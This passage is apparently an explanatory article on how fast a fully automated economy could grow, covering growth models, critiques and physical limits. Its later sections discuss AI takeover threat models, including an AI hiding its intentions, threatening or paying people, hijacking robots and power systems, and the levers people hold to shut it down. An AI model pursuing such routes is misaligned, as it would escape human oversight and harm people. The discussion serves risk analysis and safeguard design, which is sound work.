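With everything included, the economy doubles every 3.0 years at current use or every 2.2 years at emergency use. A six-month average lag for structures means they take about a year to build, which is at the fast end of what companies now achieve. A later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that switching to solar power would slow growth further, to at most 0.48 a year before lags and consumption.

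Consumption makes the biggest difference to the growth rate. Binder sets it with a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consuming now against having more later. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody knows how people would behave if waiting a year could double their wealth. He argues that competition would push countries and companies to reinvest most of what they produce. If two countries started out equal and grew at 0.8 and 0.4 a year, the faster one would be more than twice as large after two years. But voters might not accept several years of flat living standards while the economy grew faster than ever before.

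### The premise of full automation

These calculations show how fast an economy could grow if machines could do all the work, but not that machines will be able to. Grilo (2026) makes this criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, arguing that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

Binder argues separately that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work people can do at a competitive cost, would soon lead to capable robots. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects move. He also thinks a simple machine under intelligent control can do skilled work. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses,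 which have only two rigid fingers.

Part of the difficulty is how AGI is defined. Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, so if AGI has to be able to do every remote job, it can control robots by definition. But then it may arrive much later than AI that can only do office work. A robot catching a falling part also can't take an hour over a decision or undo a mistake, as an engineer at a screen can. And the hook is a weaker example than it seems, because the wearer feels some of the grip force through the cable and harness that work it.

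Even perfectly controlled machines would need repairs, which people still mostly do. In the model, wear is an average loss that the economy offsets by making replacements, and installing them never requires a person.

### Could chips hold everything up?

Some readers of Binder's series expect advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. Chip plants are complex and slow to build, and depend on very specialised suppliers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the patterns on the most advanced chips. One reader suggested that chips might not limit the first doubling of the economy but could limit the fourth.

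Binder replies that robots and chips together make up only a small fraction of economic output, so the economy could afford to spend far more on them. Long lead times also matter less if chipmakers build early and on a larger scale. If a chip plant takes three years to build and the economy grows at 0.59 a year, the economy will be e^(0.59 × 3) = 5.9 times as large when the plant opens. Chipmakers would therefore have to start building almost six times as much capacity as a steady economy would need. That would be expensive but not ruinous for an industry that takes up 1 per cent of output.

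Spending more money can't remove every delay. Engineers need time to learn why a new chip process produces faulty wafers, and a plant that opens on schedule may take many months to produce good chips reliably. Binder has acknowledged that he has not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the model's larger industries. Other specialised products could also be hidden bottlenecks. For example, the tables have a figure for machinery as a whole, which can't show whether the world has enough grinding machines to make robot gears.

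The economy could use older chips for some jobs, and AI programs have been getting cheaper to run. A chip shortage would therefore be more likely to slow growth for several years than to stop it.

### Work that stays with people

A more basic objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate. If machines do 99 of the 100 steps in a process but the last step still takes a person as long as before, output can grow only until every available worker is doing that step.

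Binder argues that production can grow a lot even before AI can do every task. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to that task, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. He also points out that the economy in his model needs builders and machinists, so it doesn't matter whether AI can replace babysitters or singers.

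The arithmetic is right for interchangeable workers. But the last tasks in a factory are likely to include diagnosing rare faults and repairing damaged equipment, and it takes years to train someone to do those. If only a tenth of the freed workers could learn the job, and they made up nearly the whole workforce, production could grow about threefold instead of 20-fold. (The original 5 per cent of workers would gain another 9.5 per cent, for a total of 14.5 per cent.)

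At one doubling a year, production would reach the 20-fold limit in only 4.3 years. If people had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, which would take 2.3 years. By the same reasoning, the labour saving of about three-quarters that Xiaomi claims for its phone factory would allow only fourfold growth.

### Slow adoption and limited demand

Companies often take decades to make full use of a new technology because they have to redesign their work around it, retrain staff and wait for old equipment to wear out. Binder accepts that this could delay an industrial explosion by a few years, but considers that small compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, which needed new roads and tracks.

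This is convincing for software but less so for robots, which need factories, maintenance and safety approval. Adoption would not have to be even, though. The investment formula shows that a small automated sector can overtake a large conventional one if it is free to keep reinvesting, so a few permissive regions could be enough. Binder applies the same reasoning to regulation. If one country forbids automated factories, another can build them and become much richer, which makes a worldwide ban hard to maintain. His argument is weaker against rules that slow construction everywhere, such as planning laws and limits on new power lines, because these can hold growth back without any country banning automated factories.

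Other critics ask who would buy so many goods. A family won't buy a new car every other day, however cheap cars become. Binder calculates that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and a tenfold increase is only about three and a third doublings. In the early years, automated factories would also buy most of one another's output as they expanded.

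Demand from other factories can't justify growth indefinitely. A company builds a machine-tool plant because it expects someone to use the tools, and eventually a person, company or government has to want the final product. After a tenfold increase, that demand might come from large projects such as space industry, or from competition between states. Owners who expected demand to level off would stop reinvesting well before it did, much as arms factories stopped expanding when wartime orders ended. So limited demand is a weak objection to the first few doublings but a stronger one to later ones.

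### Why most economists expect much less

Mainstream forecasts are much lower. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would add only about 1 per cent to American output over ten years. He expected companies to use AI profitably for about 4.6 per cent of work within the decade and cut the cost of that work by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.7 per cent, and extra investment adds a little more.

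Acemoglu took the abilities of AI in about 2023 as given and estimated what they were worth, whereas Binder assumes that machines can do everything and asks how fast they could multiply. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, which counts against using the 1 per cent figure as a forecast. But this progress is not evidence for annual doubling, because it doesn't show that machines can build and maintain an industrial economy without people.

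The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises the theory rather than the premise. It responds to two earlier reports that define explosive growth as at least 30 per cent a year, and describes them as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Both reports rely on a formula in which output is proportional to capital, *Y* = *AK*, where *A* is a constant. In most economic models, the tenth machine adds less output than the first because there are too few people to operate them all. In this formula, every machine adds the same amount, so growth never slows.

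Binder's equation has the same property, since doubling every industry doubles everything the economy makes. This assumption is more reasonable for robot labour, because the economy can make an operator for every machine, than for things the economy can't make, such as good building land and rich ore. The model accounts for ore by increasing the amount of equipment that mines need, but makes no similar adjustment for land. Critics of explosive growth also point out that new ideas are getting harder to find. This matters for theories that depend on faster research, but not for Binder's calculation, which assumes that technology stays the same.

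In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and growth, the sceptic agrees that AI could be transformative but notes that earlier transformative technologies did not bring explosive growth. Rich economies have adopted several waves of new technology since the first Industrial Revolution without a lasting jump in growth. The sceptic still sees some chance of explosive growth, because growth has accelerated before and has reached double digits in some countries that were catching up. Supporters of the explosive growth hypothesis would answer that electricity and computers always needed people to work with them, whereas fully automated machines would not. The historical record is good evidence that partial automation won't be enough, but it can't show what full automation would do, because no economy has ever been fully automated.

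The forecasts also differ partly because they measure different things. Binder counts physical output, while most economists forecast GDP, which weights each product by its price. Suppose that a fifth of all spending goes on manufactured goods and the rest on services that robots can't provide. If factories double their output in a year and their prices halve, people spend the same amount on goods as before. GDP adjusted for inflation would then grow by about 15 per cent (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). That is faster than any large economy has grown for long, but only half the 30 per cent threshold used in the reports on explosive growth.

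## What physical limits would planetary-scale production meet?

Robots could do the manual labour of a billion people without straining the planet's resources. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows about one kilowatt per robot. The 0.9 to 2.9 billion robots needed for that much labour would use 0.9 to 2.9 terawatts (trillion watts), compared with the roughly 19 terawatts the world uses now. At 70 kilograms each, the robots would together weigh at most about 200 million tonnes, roughly a tenth of the steel the world makes in a year. Physical limits would start to matter if output kept doubling after that.

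### Metals and fuels

Miners generally take the richest ore first. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent, so a tonne of copper now takes about 200 tonnes of ore. Binder assumes that almost all the copper ever mined is still in use, which means that doubling the world's equipment would require mining as much again. He also assumes that halving the grade doubles the equipment a mine needs:

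| Size of economy | Copper in newly mined ore | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

In rock that contains less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary minerals instead of forming separate grains. Extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting copper from its own minerals. Before mining reached such rock, most electrical equipment could switch to aluminium, which is far more plentiful. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

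Nickel, lead and zinc mines, like copper mines, would need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings. Iron is so abundant that tenfold extraction would raise the requirement by a factor of at most 1.4. Binder calculates that costlier metals would lower an automated economy's growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output.

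That average could hide shortages of particular elements. Dysprosium, which helps motor magnets work at high temperatures, occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions. Miners might therefore have to process 50 to 100 times the mass of the dysprosium they need. Robot makers could use weaker magnets, but the motors would be heavier.

Binder expects only oil to run short. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, enough for 40 years at the present rate of use. He estimates that duplicating the world's buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel used in the process. On these figures, oil would run out when the economy was 2.5 to 3.1 times its present size. He puts the limit somewhat later in his summary, where he says a fourfold increase would largely exhaust reserves. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times larger,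 and coal much longer, but burning them would severely damage the climate.

Binder therefore also models economies that run entirely on electricity, using costs projected for 2030:

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| The same, with oil and gas costing five times as much | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
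| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

These figures leave out construction delays and consumption. The solar figure is also optimistic because four hours of storage can't carry a grid through a winter night. Binder later estimated that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double, which is more realistic.

### Heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (600 billion billion joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives an average of 19 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is

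19 × 10¹² watts / 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres ≈ 0.037 watts per square metre

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts of heating per square metre, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment, and would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. Waste heat would have to grow 105-fold, or double 6.7 times, to match that heating. This would take less than seven years if energy use doubled every year along with output, about 15 years at Binder's slower doubling time of 2.2 years, and about 275 years at the 2025 growth rate of 1.7 per cent.

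Some of today's energy use adds no heat, because wind turbines and dams capture energy that would have become heat anyway. Fossil fuels supply 86 per cent of the total, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. Counting only their heat raises the number of doublings to 6.9. Carbon Brief also notes that roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost during combustion. Electricity from wind and sunlight could do the same work with less than half the energy, but that saving can be made only once and would add little more than one doubling.

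If fossil fuels powered the growth, carbon dioxide would become a problem before waste heat did. Burning fossil fuels now emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and roughly half stays in the air. If emissions doubled every year, the concentration would reach twice its pre-industrial level in about five years. Carbon dioxide would also remain in the air for centuries after the machines stopped producing waste heat.

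Solar panels add heat only to the extent that they are darker than the ground they cover, which would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Suppose a site gets an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night, and its panels deliver 40 watts of electricity per square metre. If the panels reflect 10 per cent of the light and the sand beneath them reflected 35 per cent, they absorb an extra 50 watts, or 1.25 watts for each watt of electricity. On darker ground that reflected 20 per cent, the extra heat is only 0.5 watts for each watt of electricity, compared with about 3 watts from a nuclear plant.

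Solar is already growing quickly. It accounted for more than a quarter of the increase in world energy supply in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

Forethought also mentions a heat limit, but puts it at the point where the Earth produces significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun. Serious warming would begin at about 1 per cent of that level.

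### Land, water and waste

At 40 watts per square metre, solar panels producing 18 terawatts would cover 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden and 0.3 per cent of the world's land. Covering all the land, including farms, forests and ice sheets, would produce about 6,000 terawatts, or 8.4 doublings more. If people gave up a tenth of the land to panels, production would reach the land limit after about five doublings, sooner than the waste-heat limit.

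Forethought calculates that the Earth could support 100 trillion humanoid robots if they ran on 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it. Those robots would need 10,000 terawatts, more than solar panels covering all the world's land could supply. Panels on a tenth of the land could power 600 billion robots at a kilowatt each, but that would leave no power for the factories that make them.

Water is more likely to limit production in particular places than worldwide. Industry, including power stations, takes a little under a fifth of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw each year, according to United Nations figures. After three doublings, industry would need about 6,400 cubic kilometres a year, more than people withdraw for all purposes today. Removing the salt from that much seawater, at 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, would take about 2.6 terawatts,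 less than 2 per cent of the power the economy would then be using. Inland factories would also need pipelines, and coastal ones would have to dispose of the brine.

Mining waste can grow faster than metal output. The world crushes 4.6 billion tonnes of ore a year to produce about 23 million tonnes of copper. Producing ten times as much copper from ore with 0.15 per cent copper would mean crushing about 150 billion tonnes, a 33-fold increase. Most of it would become fine, wet waste, which operators usually store behind dams and which can poison rivers if a dam fails. Operators can contain this waste and treat the water, but this takes land, equipment and time that a growth model based on mining costs may not fully include.

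### How fast could the energy supply double?

A solar panel can't power the production of more panels until it has produced as much energy as it took to make. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, this energy payback time is ten days. In general, an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than

*g* = 1 / payback time

Here that is 0.1 a day, so output takes at least (ln 2)/0.1 = 7 days to double.

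Today's large solar installations take about a year to pay back their energy, partly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers a much flimsier design that lasts one year, a plastic film that unrolls over the ground like the sheeting farmers put around crops. A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes about 4 megajoules to make. At 40 watts, it would produce that much in 28 hours. Cables, batteries and factories lengthen the doubling time:

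| Where the power goes | Energy payback | Shortest doubling time, with factories and production delays |
|---|---|---|
| Used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |

Slow transport between production steps could stretch the longest of these to about a month. If the energy supply started at 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days, solar panels would cover all the world's land in four and a half months.

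Some materials would run short first. The design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Copper could become a problem sooner than Binder says. He expects that only once panels cover most of the land, but in his own table, a 1,000-terawatt system covering a sixth of the land would need 884 million tonnes of copper, out of known reserves of 980 million.

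The panels also contain lead. An 18-terawatt system would hold about 1.1 million tonnes of it, and if the panels lasted one year, workers or robots would have to collect and recycle that much every year to keep it out of the soil.

The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. More importantly, energy is only one part of the economy. In Binder's model of an economy using present technology and no equipment for human workers, making energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then limit growth. Binder acknowledges that robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains, could slow growth more than energy does.

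### Flies, rats and factories

Forethought suggests that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, partly because small things are faster to build. Suppose one machine is a tenth as long as another of the same design, and the tips of their arms move at the same speed. The smaller machine's arms travel a tenth as far, so it can assemble a copy of itself in a tenth of the time. It also has ten times as much surface area per unit of volume, which helps it take in materials and get rid of heat.

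Living things show the same pattern. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks under good conditions. Forethought chose flies and rats because they have brains and so might resemble machines capable of complex work. Its estimate that fruit flies can double in about one day assumes that a female lays 100 eggs on her first day as an adult and that every egg survives. *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table* reports doubling times of 3.7 to 5.9 days for house flies from Saudi dairies. Although house flies are a different species, these measurements support an estimate of several days better than an estimate of one day.

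A reader of Forethought's note pointed out that evolution may not have found the fastest possible doubling time, so animals' doubling times don't set a speed limit for machines. But this doesn't show that machines could double as fast as animals.

A fly has low closure because its food already contains amino acids and vitamins that other organisms made. Algae are a fairer comparison with factories because they grow from light, water, air and a few minerals. The fastest double every couple of hours, but organisms do very different work from factories. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or form large, stable structures.

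The advantage of small size also disappears for some industrial processes. A furnace a tenth as long has ten times as much surface for its volume, so it loses heat much faster, which is one reason steelmakers build large ones. Chips also take just as long to make when the robots are smaller. If robots doubled every two weeks and chips took 12 weeks to make, manufacturers would have to start making 64 times as many chips as they were installing. Chipmaking, now 1 per cent of output, could then grow to take up much of the economy.

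Forethought proposes that simple replicators could multiply first and then switch to building complex machines, either by instinct or on instructions from AI. The replicators wouldn't need to build a chip plant in every generation, but they would still have to build one eventually. Forethought notes that a fly, unlike a computer, can't run whatever program someone writes for it.

Its other argument extrapolates from past reductions in manufacturing costs to a world with a billion times more robots than today. This gives a doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how fast costs fall. No robot could build another in less than a second, so the method is unreliable over such a large increase.

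### Molecular manufacturing

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines small enough to build objects by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he calculated that arrays of these machines could make a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or about three hours. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms, so a single mechanical arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to build it. Finishing in three hours would take about 5 million billion arms.

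Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that machines could not build things by placing individual atoms. He wrote that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and that the mechanical fingers needed would not all fit, because they are made of atoms too. He added that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were holding.

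Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. A tool would carry one reactive molecule at its tip and press it against the chosen spot. He pointed out that ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells, already build precise structures. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that life has never made steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said his machines would work without water or enzymes. Smalley then objected that without something like an enzyme to guide the reaction, pushing two molecules together would not reliably produce the intended bond.

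Smalley's argument about fingers was weak because it attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. Some enzymes also work in almost dry solvents. Smalley's demand for workable chemistry was stronger, because a factory needs a reliable reaction for every step and *Nanosystems* offers calculations rather than experiments. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended experiments.

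Researchers have shown that some individual steps are possible. In 2003, a Japanese group used only mechanical force from a microscope's tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back. In 2012, an Australian-led group made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom placed precisely in silicon. In 2013, chemists in Manchester built a molecule that joined amino acids in a set order, though it took hours to form bonds that a ribosome forms in a fraction of a second. None of these devices could build a copy of itself, and nobody has made the general-purpose assembler that Drexler described.

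Even a working assembler would need energy and materials. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so building atom by atom could at most halve the energy needed to make those metals. Binder expects a nanotechnology economy that stored power overnight and sent it long distances to take weeks to double its energy supply. If it produced and used everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

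## What would change if AI no longer depended on human labour?

AI might stop needing people long before production reached these limits. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls this self-sufficient AI. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a set of AI systems, along with the chips, robots and industry supporting them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

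### The work that keeps AI running

Today's AI would fail that test within weeks:

| What people do | What would happen if they stopped |
|---|---|
| Run power stations and the grid, and deliver fuel | Widespread blackouts within a month |
| Service cooling systems, batteries and generators | Servers start to overheat after about a week |
| Replace failed servers | Computing capacity shrinks over several years |
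| Make chips, and the machines that make chips | Nothing replaces the chips that wear out |
| Mine quartz and metals, and put up new buildings | Expansion stops when stocks run out |

The times for power and cooling come from a speculative day-by-day sketch in the newsletter The Roko Report. Power could easily fail sooner, because grid operators must constantly match supply to demand and many gas plants keep little fuel on site. At most data centres, backup generators would add only a day or two.

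Chips would last longer. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the processors that run AI last five to seven years. If they failed at a steady rate and lasted six years on average, about 15 per cent of those still working would fail each year, and half would be gone after about four years. The equipment around them may not last that long. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that rapid swings in the power AI draws are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than expected.

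AI does little of this upkeep itself. Its most established use in data centres is predicting when equipment such as a cooling unit will need service, according to IEEE Spectrum, and a technician then does the work. Data centres with their own power plants would still need people to run and fuel those plants, and Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports growing doubts about whether such sites are reliable enough to attract investors. A data centre that connects to the grid instead can be ready in a year, but the energy infrastructure to supply it may take ten, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*.

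In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She wants someone to map their work in detail and track how the number changes. Lee doubts that machines and textbooks could replace these people. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

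### Could AI take over without robots?

An AI with long-term goals would have a strong reason not to kill the people who keep it running. AI Impacts argues that even an AI that believed it could replace them would be risking its future on untested skills. If it practised first, by running a power grid or making chips, people would be much more likely to notice than if it only hid its intentions.

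A commenter objected that the post overlooks partial solutions. An AI could, for instance, get by with far fewer chips. At the failure rate above, 1 per cent of today's chips would still work after about 28 years, though chips would probably fail faster as they aged. The AI would have decades to learn chipmaking if it could keep the remaining chips powered and cooled, so power is the more urgent problem.

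Robots and automated factories would remove the constraints that come with depending on human labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar write in a note for Forethought that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. They expect that, other things being equal, a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner.

An AI needs to be self-sufficient only if it intends to do without people altogether. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world, and stay in control, while people still did important physical work, because it could pay, persuade or threaten them. She is most concerned about how many people it would need. If that number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

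Lee doubts that so few could do it. Even if robots did 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do the rest, and the same is true of forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. AI Impacts likewise expects a scattered workforce to be much harder to win over than a small, chosen group.

An AI would not need to win over most of these workers, though. A miner whose wages arrive on time has little reason to ask whether the orders ultimately come from a person or an AI. The shortage of capable robots therefore protects well against an AI that would kill everyone soon, but much less against one that gains power through ordinary companies and governments.

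In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt that goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and be able to carry on without them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would be in no hurry. On that view, it could take over first and become able to carry on without people later.

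An AI could also use machines that people built for other purposes. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to rogue AI agents that had gained control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. The participants first needed to establish who was behind the attack. Hijacked robots could do enormous damage in a few days, but they could not support an AI for long without people to charge and repair them.

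### What people could still cut off

As long as people run the power stations, they can in principle shut AI down. Cutting the power works within hours or days. Withholding new chips is far slower, since half the existing ones would still work after four years. But it is harder to evade, because chip plants are large and rare. A small workshop that assembles robots from bought parts would be harder for inspectors to find.

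Such measures work best early, before AI controls much infrastructure and while people can still agree that something is wrong. Later they could do immense damage. Vermeer examined three ways the United States might respond to a rogue AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and deploying a specialised AI against it. The first two would also cripple hospitals, banks and food deliveries, and the third would need an AI that people could trust.

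Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes planning for both containment and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that losing control of an AI does less harm. Water and power systems that staff can run by hand, for example, would make it easier to disconnect a network. Automation tends to remove that option, along with the workers who could refuse to keep a dangerous system running.

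### Industrial output as military power

Governments may be reluctant to slow automation because they fear one another. In Binder's account, a fully automated economy could make more of every kind of weapon than any rival, without defence workers, and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A country with few people but a large automated industry could field more firepower than a much more populous one.

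A head start would give an automated economy a large lead if growth were fast. If two equal economies each doubled their output every year once automated, and one began two years earlier, it would produce four times as much as the other. If output doubled only every three years, the leader would produce 1.6 times as much. The lead would be smaller still at the beginning, when the first doubling could take four to seven years.

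Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. This comparison holds only if AI speeds up research as well as production. An economy growing at 2.3 per cent a year takes 30 years to double, and it develops better technology during that time. An automated economy could double simply by building more of the same factories, which would give it twice as many fighter planes rather than planes 30 years more advanced.

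Industrial superiority doesn't always bring victory. The United States vastly outproduced North Vietnam and still lost the war. A country with nuclear weapons that could survive an attack might deter a rival with four times its output, unless the rival used that output to build defences or find the weapons. A country that was behind might also attack its rival's new factories before they multiplied, so a head start could make war more likely.

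Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage. Such a government might lose the race to build the most capable AI but win the industrial race, for instance by forcing its people to accept low living standards while it reinvested. Democracies have made similar choices in wartime, but their voters might not accept them in peacetime.

### Rulers who don't need workers or soldiers

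Binder sees a related danger within countries. Governments have usually needed citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies, which has given citizens some power over them. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation could let every government do the same.

Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Obedient machines would have removed that obstacle, but a ruler who relied on them would depend on whoever or whatever controlled them. Planned Obsolescence describes a stage at which human workers only get in the way of AI production. By then, Cotra expects every country to rely entirely on an automated military, which would make it trivial for AI systems to take over if they wanted to.

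Democracy can survive wealth that needs few workers. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and it remains a democracy. But its government still taxes wages and needs its people's work, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if a government needed neither. Much would depend on how ownership was distributed and on laws about who may command automated police and soldiers. Both would be easier to settle while workers could still strike.

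### Houses, health and goods

The same machines could make people much better off. Forethought expects cheap physical labour to make it possible to relieve hunger and disease and to give everyone the comfort only the very richest have now. Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation, everyone in the world could have the living standard of a wealthy American. Robots could build homes and hospitals, and cook, clean and drive for people who can't.

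Reinvesting more of the economy's output might reduce people's consumption only briefly. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services left for people. If consumption fell from today's four-fifths of output to half, it would return to its old level after about 14 months. These figures apply only once the economy is growing at its full rate, after the slower transition.

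More physical output would help with some problems more than others. Robots could make a house much cheaper to build, but in an expensive city much of the price is the land. Hospitals could have as many beds, scanners and cleaners as they needed, but new drugs would still need trials long enough to reveal side effects. Hunger persists because of poverty and war, even though the world already grows enough food for everyone. If people lost their wages, they would need another claim on what the machines produced, such as shares, public services or cash payments.

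### Replicators that need outside help

Engineers have been designing safeguards for self-replicating machines for decades, mostly with tiny machines in mind. The main safeguard is broadcast architecture. Each machine in von Neumann's design carries a complete description of itself, but in a broadcast system, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains, an outside computer holds the description and transmits instructions one step at a time. The replicators carry out each step without storing the plan, so they all stop if the transmitter stops.

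Self-replicating machines can be designed so that they can't function on their own, which Freitas and Merkle call "inherently safe". This design also makes the machines smaller and lets an operator switch them quickly to a different product. A designer can add a second safeguard by making the machines depend on "vitamins", which are parts or chemicals they cannot make and that do not occur in nature. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also lists a shutdown signal among the possible safeguards.

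These measures are well suited to preventing accidents, such as replicators escaping and multiplying in the wild. They protect much less well against a hostile AI, because it could run the transmitter. Forethought imagines replicators that take their instructions from AI. The need for vitamins is a stronger check if people control the supply, but it also limits growth, so competing companies and countries would have good reason to design replicators without it.

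The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, turned ideas of this kind into guidelines after a workshop on research policy. The June 2000 version says replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It also recommends encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A damaged copy would then fail instead of passing on a small change, which would keep the machines from evolving.

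The Foresight Institute took the US rules on recombinant DNA research as an example of a scientific community regulating itself. But laboratories that break those rules can lose government funding, and the institute's nanotechnology guidelines had no comparable penalty. A later version consisted of self-assessment scorecards, and the sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), was still a draft. The guidelines remain untested because nobody has built the machines they were meant to govern.

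### Rules for robots and their factories

Ordinary robots already exist in the millions, and Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a single software update or hack could turn many of them against people. They suggest several possible rules for mobile robots:

- Robots accept software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station.
- They ignore wireless signals except from authorised controllers.
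- They broadcast their location and status, and have a safe way to shut down.
- They have no more speed, strength or computing power than their job requires.
- Artificial general intelligence may not run on a robot's controller or reprogram it without human approval.

Vermeer and colleagues would also consider banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. They want a dedicated authority to oversee robots, much as the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft.

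Some of these rules conflict with the way companies now build robots. Many of Physical Intelligence's early customers have robots that receive movement commands from the cloud. A regulator could authorise the company's servers, but then anyone who took over those servers could command all the robots at once. The emergency channel that lets an authorised person override a robot would be an equally attractive target. Limiting robots to what one job requires would also remove the main reason to buy a general-purpose machine.

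Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions would have economic costs, that companies might follow the wording of a ban while evading its purpose, and that it would be hard to inspect so many robots. Even after an inspector has counted a robot's motors, its owner can change its software.

Their proposals mostly concern the design and use of robots rather than the factories that make them. Monitoring production would also be useful, because a large, unexplained increase in robot-making capacity could be an early sign that someone, or some AI, was building an independent workforce. Counting precision reducers would be a practical way to do this, since every humanoid needs many of them. This method would miss machines that use other kinds of joint, and it would stop working if automated factories began making their own gears.
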